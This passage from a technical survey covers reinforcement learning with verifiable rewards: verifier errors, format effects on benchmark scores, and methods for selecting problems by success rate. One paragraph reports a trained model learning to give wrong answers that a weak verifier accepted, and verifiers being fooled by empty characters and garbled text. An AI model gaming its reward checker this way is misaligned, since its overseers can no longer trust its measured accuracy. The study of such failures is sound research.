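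Leaving out problems with awkward answers is easy, but it can make the trained model less accurate. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 easily checked problems from another collection, it scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math, compared with 58.6% when they trained it on hard-to-check problems with the same flawed verifier. The two collections differ in other ways, so answer format may not explain the whole gap.

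A second verifier that checks only the rejected answers can recover many of the correct ones. When Huang and colleagues added an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as the second verifier while training Qwen2.5-7B, the average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, and training took about 26% longer. They then fine-tuned the same small model to judge answers. It became more accurate on a fixed set of examples, but Qwen2.5-7B learned to produce wrong answers that it accepted, and the best benchmark average was only 55.6%. In separate tests, empty characters and garbled text could fool every verifier that wrote out its reasoning, while verifiers that gave a direct verdict were more robust.

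Anyone who adds such a verifier should have a more reliable judge check a sample of accepted answers throughout training. If the reward rises but true accuracy does not, the model has probably learned to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts. In Egashira and colleagues' runs, using an accurate but resource-intensive verifier for one step in ten was enough to make learning slower instead of letting it plateau, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it for one step in two.

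Programming often has the opposite problem, in which the checker accepts wrong answers. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that public unit tests caught 82% to 91% of wrong programs and let the rest pass. Making a code verifier stricter means writing more and better tests, and loosening the comparison would not help.

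## How much of the measured gain is answer format

A strict checker can reject right answers in a test as well as in training. If a base model often solves a problem but writes the answer where the checker doesn't search, training can raise its score just by changing where it writes the answer. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from a multiple-choice question about a runner's speed. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After reinforcement learning, the model put B in a box. A checker that accepts only boxed answers marks the first response wrong and the second right.

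### Strict and lenient scores

A *strict* score counts an answer only if it is right and in the required form. A *lenient* score also counts a right answer elsewhere in the response. If the gap is the lenient score minus the strict one, then

strict gain = (gap before training − gap after training) + lenient gain

The part in brackets is the gain from format.

*Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) applied this formula to GRPO runs of 100 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. The models had to write the answer to each grade-school problem after four hash marks. The lenient program used the number after the marks if there was one, and otherwise the last number in the response.

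Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had a strict score of 11.1% and a lenient score of 70.8%, a gap of 59.7 points. After training, both scores were 75.4%. The strict gain of 64.3 points therefore consists of 59.7 points from format and 4.6 points of lenient gain. The same calculation for four instruction-tuned models gives:

| Model | Strict score before | Strict score after | Gain from format | Lenient gain |
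|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1 | 75.4 | 59.7 | 4.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2 | 41.5 | 26.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7 | 91.6 | 14.1 | −0.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.6 | 85.4 | 15.8 | 4.1 |

A different prompt can remove most of a strict gain like this. Rewording the instructions raised the untrained 1.5B model's strict score from 11.1% to 54.4%, which cut the measured gain from 64 points to 20. The lenient gain hardly changed. In another control, Chang and colleagues rewarded correct answers whether or not they came after the hash marks. The 1.5B model's strict gain then averaged 7 points over three seeds, compared with 63 when the reward required the marks.

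Lenient scores can also be wrong, because the last number in a response isn't always the model's answer. People who judged a sample of the 1.5B model's responses put the real gain at 2.1 to 4.8 points, depending on how they resolved unclear cases. This is close to the lenient gain, but the 95% interval runs from −27 to +30. The human judgements therefore confirm that the strict score exaggerated the improvement, but they don't establish that the model really improved.

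### Rewarding format alone

Two studies from spring 2025 trained models with a reward that ignored whether the answer was right. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, gave a reward of 1 whenever the verifier could find a final answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model, either on 1,209 problems or on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail, with 128 prompts per batch and eight rollouts per prompt. Its scores, in percent, were:

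| Training | MATH500 | Average of six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| None, but with the sail problem solved in the prompt | 59.0 | 25.5 |
| Format reward, one problem | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Format reward, 1,209 problems | 65.0 | 28.7 |
| Correctness reward, one problem | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| Correctness reward, 1,209 problems | 73.6 | 35.9 |

In training on a single problem, the format reward raised the MATH500 score by 29 points and the correctness reward raised it by 37, so the format reward produced about 80% of the gain. Over all six tests, it produced about two-thirds. A correctness reward may also teach little besides format if the training problem is poor. When the correctness reward was used on only the last step of the sail problem, finding the cube root of 2,048, the MATH500 score was 65.4%, the same as with the format reward.

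The gain did not come from the model learning to box answers it could already work out. Before training, a larger model told to ignore the box judged 35.8% of the base model's responses correct, almost the same as the automatic score of 36.0%. The lenient and strict scores rose together during training.

A likelier cause is that up to about 40% of the base model's responses ended in repetition, which can keep a model from stating a final answer. A reward for any readable answer teaches the model to finish its responses. This raises a lenient score and helps users, although the model may reason no better than before. A gain measured by lenient scoring can therefore still include what researchers would call a format effect.

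*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, whose format-only run matched a correctness reward for about 15 steps and then stalled, covers more models. Those steps brought about 85% of the total improvement for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These are the average scores on MATH500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 after training on 17,000 problems, with eight rollouts per problem:

| Model | Before | Format only | Correctness | Format-only share of the gain |
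|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 101% |
| OctoThinker-8B (based on Llama) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 59% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |

The shares are rough because one AIME problem moves the average by 1.1 points, but the correctness reward clearly added to the gains of the Llama and Mistral models. On MATH500 alone, format-only training raised Mathstral from 51.4% to 52.0%, while the correctness reward raised it to 61.8%.

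Results also vary for a single model. On MATH500, the format reward in this study gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B about 92% of the gain it got from a correctness reward. Lyu cites an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which the share for the same model was only about half. The share depends on the prompt, the format rule and the starting score.

### Chat templates and remembered answers

Later work gave reason to be careful with the Qwen results. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5 base models scored much worse on MATH500 when the prompt used the official chat template, the fixed wrapping around each turn of a conversation. Base models are not trained with this template. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its apparent gains largely returned it to the score the untrained model got without the template. Part of a gain from format training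 may therefore only reverse a drop in score caused by the prompt.

The other reason is contamination, meaning that test problems were in the pretraining data. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, and it answered 53.6% of these truncated problems correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model completed none word for word and answered 2% correctly.

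A model that already remembers an answer may only need to learn how to present it. Wu and colleagues use this argument to explain why random rewards, which carry no information about correctness, also raised Qwen's MATH500 score. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) includes format-only rewards among the signals that might trigger memorized answers. A large gain from a format reward on MATH500 is therefore weak evidence that the base model could already do the reasoning.

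To avoid contamination, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, which faded on the ten-step problems. Wu and colleagues attribute these gains to the model learning the answer format. They did not test a format-only reward, so the experiment does not show how much of the format-only gain on MATH500 came from memorization.

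Researchers still disagree about why random rewards produce gains. Gupta and Joshi list three possible explanations: memorized problems, the general strength of the model, and *clipping* (the limit on how much one update can change the model), which can favour answers that are already likely. Format-based rewards, at least, can produce gains without clipping. In *Surrogate Signals*, which rewarded format and moderate length together, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 56.8% with clipping and 55.0% without it, up from a starting score of 36.6%.

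### Scoring the same responses twice

In October 2026, Lyu measured the effect of format on tests outside mathematics. Developers often train a model on mathematics and report that it also improves on general multiple-choice tests. To see how much of that improvement comes from the answers themselves rather than their format, Lyu ran released base models and their RLVR-trained versions on up to 500 questions per test and scored each response twice.

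The first score came from extractors (programs that find the answer in a response) copied from public code. The second came from Lyu's own extractor, which accepts a clearly stated answer in a box or in the text and applies the same rules to both models. Then

format gain = gain by the public extractor − gain by the fixed extractor

format share = format gain / gain by the public extractor

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose by 30.6 points after training when measured with an extractor that looked only for boxed answers. With the fixed extractor, the gain on the same responses was 9.8 points. Answer format therefore accounts for 20.8 points, or 68%, of the originally measured gain.

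Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the public extractors gave an average gain of 22.5 points and the fixed extractor 4.0, for a pooled format share of 82%. The pool covers 46 comparisons, each a combination of a model pair, one of three multiple-choice tests, one of two prompts and a public extractor. Lyu included only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain in which the fixed extractor could find answers about equally often for both models. The share changes with these and other choices:

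| Comparison | Format share |
|---|---|
| Main result | 82% |
| Prompt that asks for a box | 79% |
| Prompt that does not | 86% |
| Language models find the answers instead of the fixed extractor | 77% |
| All comparisons with a non-zero reported gain | 75% |
| Only the public extractor that also reads letters in the text | 56% |
| One pair on one test with a different system prompt | 31% |
| A 32-billion-parameter pair | 2% |

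The first five rows suggest that the result does not depend much on how Lyu's extractor works. The ARC example may understate the share of the gain that comes from format. On a sample of 80 questions, language models that read the full responses judged both the base and trained models to be 90% accurate.

The effect is smaller in the last three rows. An extractor that also reads letters in the text already finds more of the base model's answers. The 32B base model put nearly all its answers in boxes when asked, and its trained version rarely used a box without being asked, so training had not moved answers into boxes. This is a single pair with a different training recipe, so it is unclear whether size made the difference. On free-form mathematics, the base and trained models boxed almost every answer that the fixed extractor could find, and the format gain was close to zero for extractors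 that look only for boxes.

With the prompt that produced the 31% result, the fixed extractor found no answer in 45% of the base model's responses, compared with 24% of the trained model's. When it did find one, the two models were about equally accurate, at 55.8% and 56.7%. Most of the remaining gain came from the trained model stating an answer more often, much as in the one-example experiment.

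Lyu's figure doesn't mean that 82% of published gains are false. Lyu supplied the prompts and chose to use extractors that search for boxed answers on these tests. All four pairs come from the group behind SimpleRL-Zoo, and three Qwen pairs account for 98.5% of the total reported gain. The fixed extractor can also miss answers. In a pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, it showed a 19-point loss because training had moved answers to places it didn't search.

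A model that has learned one format can also lose points on a test that asks for another. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to box its answers and then asked it to use the four hash marks instead. Before training, 95% of its responses used the hash marks when asked. Training lowered that share by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs and raised it slightly in the fifth. The responses without hash marks almost always had a box instead.

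When two training rewards are compared and only one includes a format term, a test that requires the same format gives that run an advantage unrelated to reasoning. Saving the responses and scoring them again with a more lenient extractor takes very little compute or effort and shows how large the advantage is. Counting how often each model gives no answer also helps, since even a lenient extractor can't recover an answer from those responses.

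### Short and long training runs

Format seems to change first. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics for 600 steps. They measured strict accuracy, lenient accuracy and the *tag-rate*, the share of responses with a valid answer box or tag, whether or not the answer is right. A longer run started from the point where the first had levelled off and continued for another 2,000 steps. The results, in percent, were:

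| Measure | Before the short run | After 600 steps | Base model in the longer test | After 2,000 more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy | 5.0 | 17.5 | 5.0 | 40.8 |
| Lenient accuracy | 27.5 | 30.8 | 30.0 | 40.8 |
| Tag-rate | 9.2 | 53.3 | 10.8 | 98.3 |

After the short run, lenient accuracy had risen by 3.3 points, well within the margin of error. After the longer run, it was 10.8 points above the base model. The short run levelled off because its schedule kept lowering the learning rate (the size of each update), whereas the longer run kept the rate constant. The model could therefore still learn more when the short run levelled off. Strict accuracy also rose, so the lenient gain was still only about 30% of the strict gain.

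Du and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. About 86% of the feature strengthening happened in the first 50 steps. The strengthened features were mostly active on paragraph breaks, arithmetic operators and the symbols that surround formulas.

The researchers then added these features to the untrained model's activity while it wrote. Strict accuracy rose to 19.2% and the tag rate to 60.0%, about the same as after the short training run. The features can therefore cause most of the early improvement in strict accuracy, at least in this small model. Ablations at 3 and 7 billion parameters were inconclusive.

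### Gains beyond format

Some gains remain even when the grader can easily find the answers. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the gains under lenient grading were small but statistically distinguishable from zero for Qwen2.5-1.5B and SmolLM2, and OLMo-2 gained about 4 points with each of three seeds. Gains under lenient grading also grew with longer training. In the one-example experiment, the correctness reward led to a MATH500 score 7.4 points higher than the format reward did, although both led to similar shares of boxed answers.

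Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, compared a format reward with RENT, a method that rewards a model for being confident. Its reward is the negative entropy of the model's predictions, so it is highest when the model puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens. Neither reward uses the correct answers. Across six instruction-tuned models and five tests, RENT scored higher than format-only training in 25 of 30 cases. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the scores were:

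| Test | Before | Format only | RENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.6 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| MATH500 | 76.2 | 77.4 | 82.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 11.0 | 15.6 | 27.0 |

This is evidence that training can do more than a format reward does, although for every test except GSM8K, the models trained on the test questions, without the answers. Rewarding confidence may also help a model finish its response, so better reasoning may not explain all of the difference from format-only training.

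The gain from format-only training depends heavily on the starting model. In the same experiments, which used instruction-tuned models, it added 0.3 to 3.9 points on MATH500, compared with about 29 for the Qwen base model in the one-example study. The gains were larger on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, at 2.4 to 11.5 points. Before training, five of the six models scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the scoring program missed many of their answers.

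A comparison with random rewards can also mislead, because rewarding correct answers also favours readable ones. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared the two rewards on a late pretraining checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B that solved 2.5% of synthetic grade-school problems. Correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards only 4.3. Rewarding the right answers clearly mattered, but such a low starting score leaves room for a large gain from format.

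Worked examples in the prompt are another useful control, because they show a base model what a finished answer looks like. In one of Du and colleagues' tests, adding examples raised a base model's score on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, while the trained model scored 76.0% without them. On the harder MATH500, examples raised the base model's score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model reached 61.4%. Examples therefore account for nearly all of the gain on GSM8K but only about a third of it on MATH500.

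Even a gain unrelated to format does not necessarily mean that the model can solve new problems. Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved all 29 at least once, succeeding in 23.5% of attempts on average.

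## Choosing problems by the model's success rate

Partial credit and format rules change the reward. A developer can instead change which problems the model attempts, because many teach it nothing under a binary reward. In *SPEED-RL*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each of 1,000 competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B never solved 25.8% of them, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version never solved about 34%. Most selection methods avoid such problems and favour those the model solves about half the time.

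### Why one half

Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p, the reward is binary and the group is large. A share p of the rollouts is correct, and each of these gets a GRPO advantage of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)). The rest are wrong and get −p/√(p(1 − p)). Ignoring the signs, the average advantage is

p × (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) + (1 − p) × p/√(p(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p))

*Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this average as a rough measure of how much training on a problem changes the model, because each rollout's advantage multiplies its gradient. If the advantage isn't divided by the standard deviation, the average is 2p(1 − p). Both versions of the average are largest at p = 1/2.

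The GRPO formula assumes a large group, so the table also gives the average for groups of eight, counting uniform groups as zero:

| Success rate p | GRPO, large group | GRPO, group of eight | Without normalization | Chance that a group of eight is mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 57% |

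The peak is broad, with a large-group GRPO value of at least 0.8 for any success rate between 20% and 80%, so avoiding the extremes matters much more than choosing problems with a success rate of exactly 50%. Very hard problems are worse than the large-group formula implies, because in most of their groups every response gets the same reward.

Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by analyzing the noise in the update. They define the signal-to-noise ratio as the squared length of the average update divided by its variance. They prove that, for N rollouts and a success rate of p, this ratio is below 4Np(1 − p) when p is under 1/4 or over 3/4. With 24 rollouts and a success rate of 1%, the limit is 0.95, so the noise outweighs the signal. The theorem shows that success rates near 0 or 1 give a poor signal, but it does not cover rates from 1/4 to 3/4, so it cannot show that one half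 is best.

### A large update is not always a useful one

If a model guesses at a yes-or-no question, its success rate is one half and its advantages are as large as they can be, so the update is large even though there may be no sound reasoning to reinforce. The formula also doesn't account for how training on one problem affects performance on others. In the *POPE* experiments, adding problems that the model solved 60% of the time held back progress on hard problems more than adding problems it solved 30% of the time.

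Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, try to measure usefulness more directly. They ask how far the current model is from the best model it could become, given a penalty of strength β for drifting from its starting point. They state that this distance (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) is at least

p(1 − p)/(2β²)

which again peaks at one half. However, this inequality does not hold in general. At p = 0.5 and β = 1, their exact formula gives a distance of 0.120, while the supposed minimum is 0.125. The expression is a good approximation only when the penalty is strong. With β = 0.1, the exact distance is 4.3 at p = 0.5 and 6.7 at p = 0.1, so the harder problem has more left to teach, even if the model learns from it more slowly.

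Having more mixed groups does not guarantee better results either. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* found that the increase in mixed groups did not predict where selection improved accuracy.

### Estimating the success rate

The model's success rate on a problem, p, isn't known in advance and changes as the model learns. The most direct way to estimate it is with *screening rollouts*, a few answers sampled from the current model. The estimate is up to date but noisy, and sampling takes a lot of compute. If the true success rate is 50%, an estimate from eight rollouts has a standard error of 18 percentage points. If it is 10%, four rollouts will all fail about two-thirds of the time.

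Estimating the model's success rate on a problem from past results takes almost no extra compute, because training has already produced them, but the estimate goes out of date. In a set of 17,000 problems, each one comes up about once every 33 steps if a step uses 512 problems. If a step uses only 16, the gap is more than 1,000 steps, and the model may have changed a great deal by then.

A method called MoPPS keeps a Bayesian estimate for each problem. The textbook version of such an estimate starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

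estimated p = (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2)

After eight failures, the estimate is 10% instead of 0%, so the problem can still be selected. A developer can give older results less weight, but the estimate still depends on how recently the model tried the problem.

Another method, DOTS, predicts a problem's difficulty from the model's results on similar problems, so it can cover problems the model has not attempted. These predictions can be wrong because a small change in wording can turn an easy problem into a hard one.

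The model's *hidden state*, its internal activity after reading the problem, can also predict success. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* fits a linear predictor to it. At each step the predictor scores 24 candidate problems, and the model trains on the six with predictions nearest one half plus two others chosen at random. Scoring made runs 9% to 14% longer, because the model has to read each candidate once, though it doesn't write anything. Prompt curriculum learning (PCL) predicts success with a separate network. According to *ACTOR-CURATOR* (Gu, Light and colleagues, 2026), PCL picks the candidates with predicted success nearest one half, then corrects the network using the model's actual success rates.

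### Discarding groups after sampling

The simplest method generates full groups and throws away the uniform ones. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, call this *dynamic sampling*:

1. Draw a batch of problems and sample 16 rollouts for each.
2. Discard every group in which all rollouts are right or all are wrong.
3. Draw more problems until 512 mixed groups remain.
4. Update the model on those groups.

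DAPO trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, on about 17,000 competition problems. Adding dynamic sampling raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 42% to 50%, averaged over 32 answers per problem. Dynamic sampling was the last of five changes to GRPO, so the gain might have been different if the changes had been added in another order.

If half of all groups are mixed, dynamic sampling needs twice as many rollouts per step, so comparing methods at equal numbers of steps makes it look more efficient than it is. Yu and colleagues still report that total training time barely changed, because the model needed fewer steps and generation time depends mostly on the longest answers. The second reason applies when the whole system waits for the slowest rollout before each update, and it would not lower the bill for a developer who pays by the token.

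The groups that dynamic sampling discards would have produced no update under plain GRPO, so it neither removes signal from hard problems nor adds any. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that it discards hard problems and narrows training to those of middling difficulty, and instead adapts the number of rollouts to the problem. At a success rate of 1%, going from eight rollouts to 64 raises the chance of a mixed group from 8% to 47%, but takes eight times as much sampling compute.

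Bae and colleagues discard more than the uniform groups. Their *online difficulty filtering* starts with the problems that the model has tried least often, samples 16 rollouts for each, and keeps a group only if its share of correct answers lies within a chosen band. Sampling continues until 16 groups remain. They trained two Qwen2.5 models that had first imitated worked solutions. The average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent, were:

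| Groups kept, by share correct | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 26.3 | 39.6 |
| All except all-wrong | 24.9 | |
| All except all-right | 24.2 | |
| Mixed groups only | 27.3 | 39.9 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.9 | 28.4 | |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | 29.8 | |
| Between 0.3 and 0.7 | 30.1 | 41.8 |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 29.9 | |

The abstract reports a gain of up to 12 points, which is the 7B model's improvement on AMC problems after reinforcement learning. Compared with plain GRPO, the gain on that test was 4.8 points, and the average gain was 2.2 points.

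Filtering also beat selecting medium-difficulty problems once, before training. With that one-time selection, the 3B model scored 28.4% when a stronger model judged the difficulty and 26.3% when the starting model did. Problems that are of medium difficulty at the start may become easy as the model improves, and a fixed selection doesn't adjust for this.

The filtered runs passed plain GRPO's best validation score in fewer than half as many steps, and in less time. However, the narrowest band needed so many extra rollouts that it could lengthen training overall. Differences of a point or two in the table may be noise. Removing only the all-wrong groups or only the all-right groups lowered the average by about two points, while removing both raised it by one, for no obvious reason.

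### Rejecting problems earlier

Discarding a full group wastes every rollout in it. Zhang and colleagues' method, SPEED, tries to find out sooner:

1. Sample a few rollouts, typically four to eight, for each candidate problem.
2. Reject the problem if they are all right or all wrong.
3. For the remaining problems, generate more rollouts, to a total of 24.
4. Update the model on all 24.

The program generates the remaining rollouts for one batch together with the screening rollouts for the next, which keeps the processors busy. An impossible problem then uses, say, four rollouts instead of 24.

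Zhang and colleagues measured how long training took to reach a target accuracy on four GH200 processors. Qwen2.5-Math-7B took 13.5 hours to reach 45% on 1,000 held-out competition problems with RLOO alone, and 3.6 hours with SPEED added. Across three training sets, four tests and two model sizes, the speedups over RLOO and DAPO ranged from 1.1 to 6.1 times and averaged 3.3. These figures measure learning speed, not final accuracy. They are also provisional, because Zhang and colleagues added a notice in September 2025 that they were investigating an issue in the preprint and that its results might change.

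A short screen also rejects some useful problems. At a success rate of 10%, a full group of 24 attempts would contain both correct and incorrect answers 92% of the time, but a screen of four attempts passes the problem only 34% of the time. SPEED therefore shifts training towards problems with middling success rates more strongly than dynamic sampling does. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with RLOO, this reweighting does not change the ideal outcome, in which the model solves every problem every time. As with partial credit, that guarantee has little bearing on a model that cannot reach that outcome. In their experiments, longer screens let through problems with more extreme success rates and gave smaller speedups.

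GRESO avoids screening by skipping problems whose recent groups were uniform. This saves all the rollouts those problems would have used, but a single uniform group is weak evidence that a problem should be skipped. With eight rollouts per group, a problem with a 10% success rate produces a uniform group 43% of the time and three in a row 8% of the time. A skipping rule therefore needs to retry skipped problems occasionally, or it would permanently exclude those that were too hard early in training.

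Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that Moonshot AI released in January 2025, used a rule that does not aim for one half. It tracks each problem's success rate and samples problems in proportion to 1 minus that rate. A problem that the model solves 10% of the time comes up nine times as often as one that it solves 90% of the time. Multiplying these weights by the chance that a group of eight is mixed shows where the useful groups come from:

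| Success rate | Sampling weight | Weight × chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The rule avoids problems the model has mastered and gives the greatest weight to those it never solves. The model therefore keeps getting chances to solve them for the first time, but in many groups every attempt receives the same reward.

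### Learning what to select

A *bandit* algorithm chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and has to balance trying new ones against returning to those that have paid well. Chen and colleagues' Self-Evolving Curriculum, or SEC, applies this to categories of problems, such as difficulty levels. Each category c has a score Q(c), which starts at zero. At every step the algorithm

1. picks categories with probability proportional to exp(Q(c)/τ), where a larger τ makes the choice more random
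2. draws problems at random from the chosen categories and trains on them
3. updates each of these categories' scores to α × (mean absolute advantage) + (1 − α) × Q(c)

Training computes the advantages anyway, so SEC needs no extra rollouts. Averaging absolute advantages also works better than averaging success rates would. A category in which half the problems are impossible and half are mastered has a success rate of 50% but a mean absolute advantage of zero.

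Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on three kinds of puzzle, using the three easiest levels and testing on a harder one, and separately on mathematics. The table gives the accuracy of the best checkpoint, in percent, compared with drawing problems at random:

| Test | 3B, random | 3B, SEC | 7B, random | 7B, SEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 47.9 | 54.2 | 56.6 | 55.5 |
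| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 28.5 | 34.5 | 32.1 | 35.5 |
| ARC-1D (pattern puzzles) | 31.3 | 38.1 | 43.6 | 41.8 |
| MATH500 | 66.8 | 67.2 | 77.4 | 76.1 |
| AMC 2022–23 | 34.5 | 35.1 | 48.6 | 51.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 17.5 |

SEC helped the smaller model on all six tests but the larger one on only three. Chen and colleagues highlight a gain of "up to 33%" on AIME in their introduction. This gain is relative, from 7.5% to 10.0%, which is less than one extra problem out of 30.

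Gu and colleagues' Actor-Curator removes the need for categories. A second language model, the curator, reads a batch of candidate problems and gives each one a weight, which determines its chance of selection. After the update, the curator's reward for a selected problem is based on

average over rollouts of (new probability of the rollout / old probability) × advantage

This estimates how much the model's expected reward on that problem rose. The curator gets no reward for a large update that doesn't help, which answers part of the objection to using the size of the advantage. But the improvement on a problem can come from training on other problems in the same batch, and the curator gets no direct credit for choosing a problem that mainly helps with others. The graph and Manufactoria experiments suggest that such transfer can matter most.

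The model was Qwen2.5-3B, trained with GSPO, a relative of GRPO, for 100 steps. The curator had 0.6 billion parameters. The peak scores, in percent, were:

| Test | Random | SEC | PCL | Actor-Curator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 44.7 | 58.9 | 57.2 | 62.1 |
| Zebra | 35.1 | 36.0 | 34.1 | 37.6 |
| ARC-1D | 26.7 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 36.4 |
| MATH500 | 83.0 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 30.0 |

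The main relative gains over the best competing method are 30.5% on ARC-1D and 28.6% on AIME 2024. The AIME gain amounts to two more problems out of 30. The curator made training about 9% longer.

A comparison over a hundred steps mainly measures early learning. On Countdown problems from the training levels, SEC led random selection by 14 points in Gu and colleagues' comparison but by less than one point in Chen and colleagues' best checkpoints (86.6% against 85.9%). The setups differ, but one would expect this contrast if selection mostly makes the model learn sooner.

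### Success rates when the reward is not binary

All these methods are easiest to interpret when the average reward equals the success rate. With other rewards, the average can be misleading. Under DeepSeek-R1's sum of accuracy and format rewards, a model that always uses the tags but never solves the problem earns half the maximum. A selector that targets an average of one half would pick that problem, even though all the sampled responses to it get the same reward.

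Partial credit causes the same confusion. Suppose a model writes eight programs for each of two problems. On the first problem, four programs pass every test and four pass none. On the second, all eight pass half the tests. Both groups have a mean reward of 0.5, but only the first produces an update. The groups differ in the *variance* of their rewards, which is 0.25 in the first and 0 in the second. Bae and colleagues extend their theory in this direction and show that, for normally distributed rewards, their measure of distance is exactly the variance divided by 2β².

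Variance measures only how much the rewards differ. A group of wrong programs that pass very different numbers of tests has high variance, but the pass rate may rank those programs badly, as it often did for contest problems.

Under GRPO, SEC's score may also favour a category in which the model is learning only the format. In the puzzle runs, a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1, and when every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO turns this small bonus into full-sized advantages. If half of those answers are in the right format, the mean absolute advantage is 1, the highest possible value. The effect disappears once every answer is in the right format, and it is much smaller with RLOO.

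Selecting problems by full correctness instead avoids these errors but can cancel the benefit of partial credit. During the pass-rate warm-up on Manufactoria's HAS problems, fewer than one program in 10,000 was fully correct. Dynamic sampling based on full correctness would have discarded almost every group, including the ones that made later success possible. A team that uses partial credit to reach unsolved problems therefore has to keep the filter from removing them.

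A format gate distorts the estimate in the other direction. If a model solves a problem 60% of the time but formats only 5% of its answers correctly, and the two are independent, its measured success rate is 3%. A screen of four rollouts would reject the problem 89% of the time, even though the model mainly needs practice with the format. Also measuring correctness with a lenient checker would distinguish formatting failures from wrong answers.

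If the reference answer is wrong, or the verifier can't parse any correct form of it, the measured success rate stays at zero however good the model becomes. Dynamic sampling then generates a full group of responses each time the problem comes up and discards them all. The Kimi rule gives the problem the highest possible weight for the rest of training.

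## What success-rate selection gains once its cost is counted

Developers often compare a selection method with ordinary training after the same number of steps, which is misleading if the method uses more compute per step, as dynamic sampling does. If each step takes twice as many rollouts, 300 steps use as many tokens as 600 steps of plain GRPO, and GRPO might have done better with the extra 300 steps.

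Vikash Singh and colleagues designed their November 2026 study, *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, around this problem. They gave every method the same budget of generated tokens, counting rollouts it discards, and also compared the methods at equal GPU time. The two comparisons can give different results because some steps, such as predicting a model's success on a problem from its hidden state, take time but generate no tokens.

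The study has 1,668 training runs, averaging under an hour each, on six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Most of the selection runs used numeric-answer competition problems from levels 3 to 5 of MATH, where 5 is the hardest. Each step used eight problems with eight rollouts each, and the budgets ranged from 8 to 35 million tokens. Singh and colleagues measured pass@1 on 200 held-out problems when the budget ran out, without picking the best checkpoint. They recorded each study's hypotheses and main comparisons beforehand, but in internal files, so only the project's own records show the timing.

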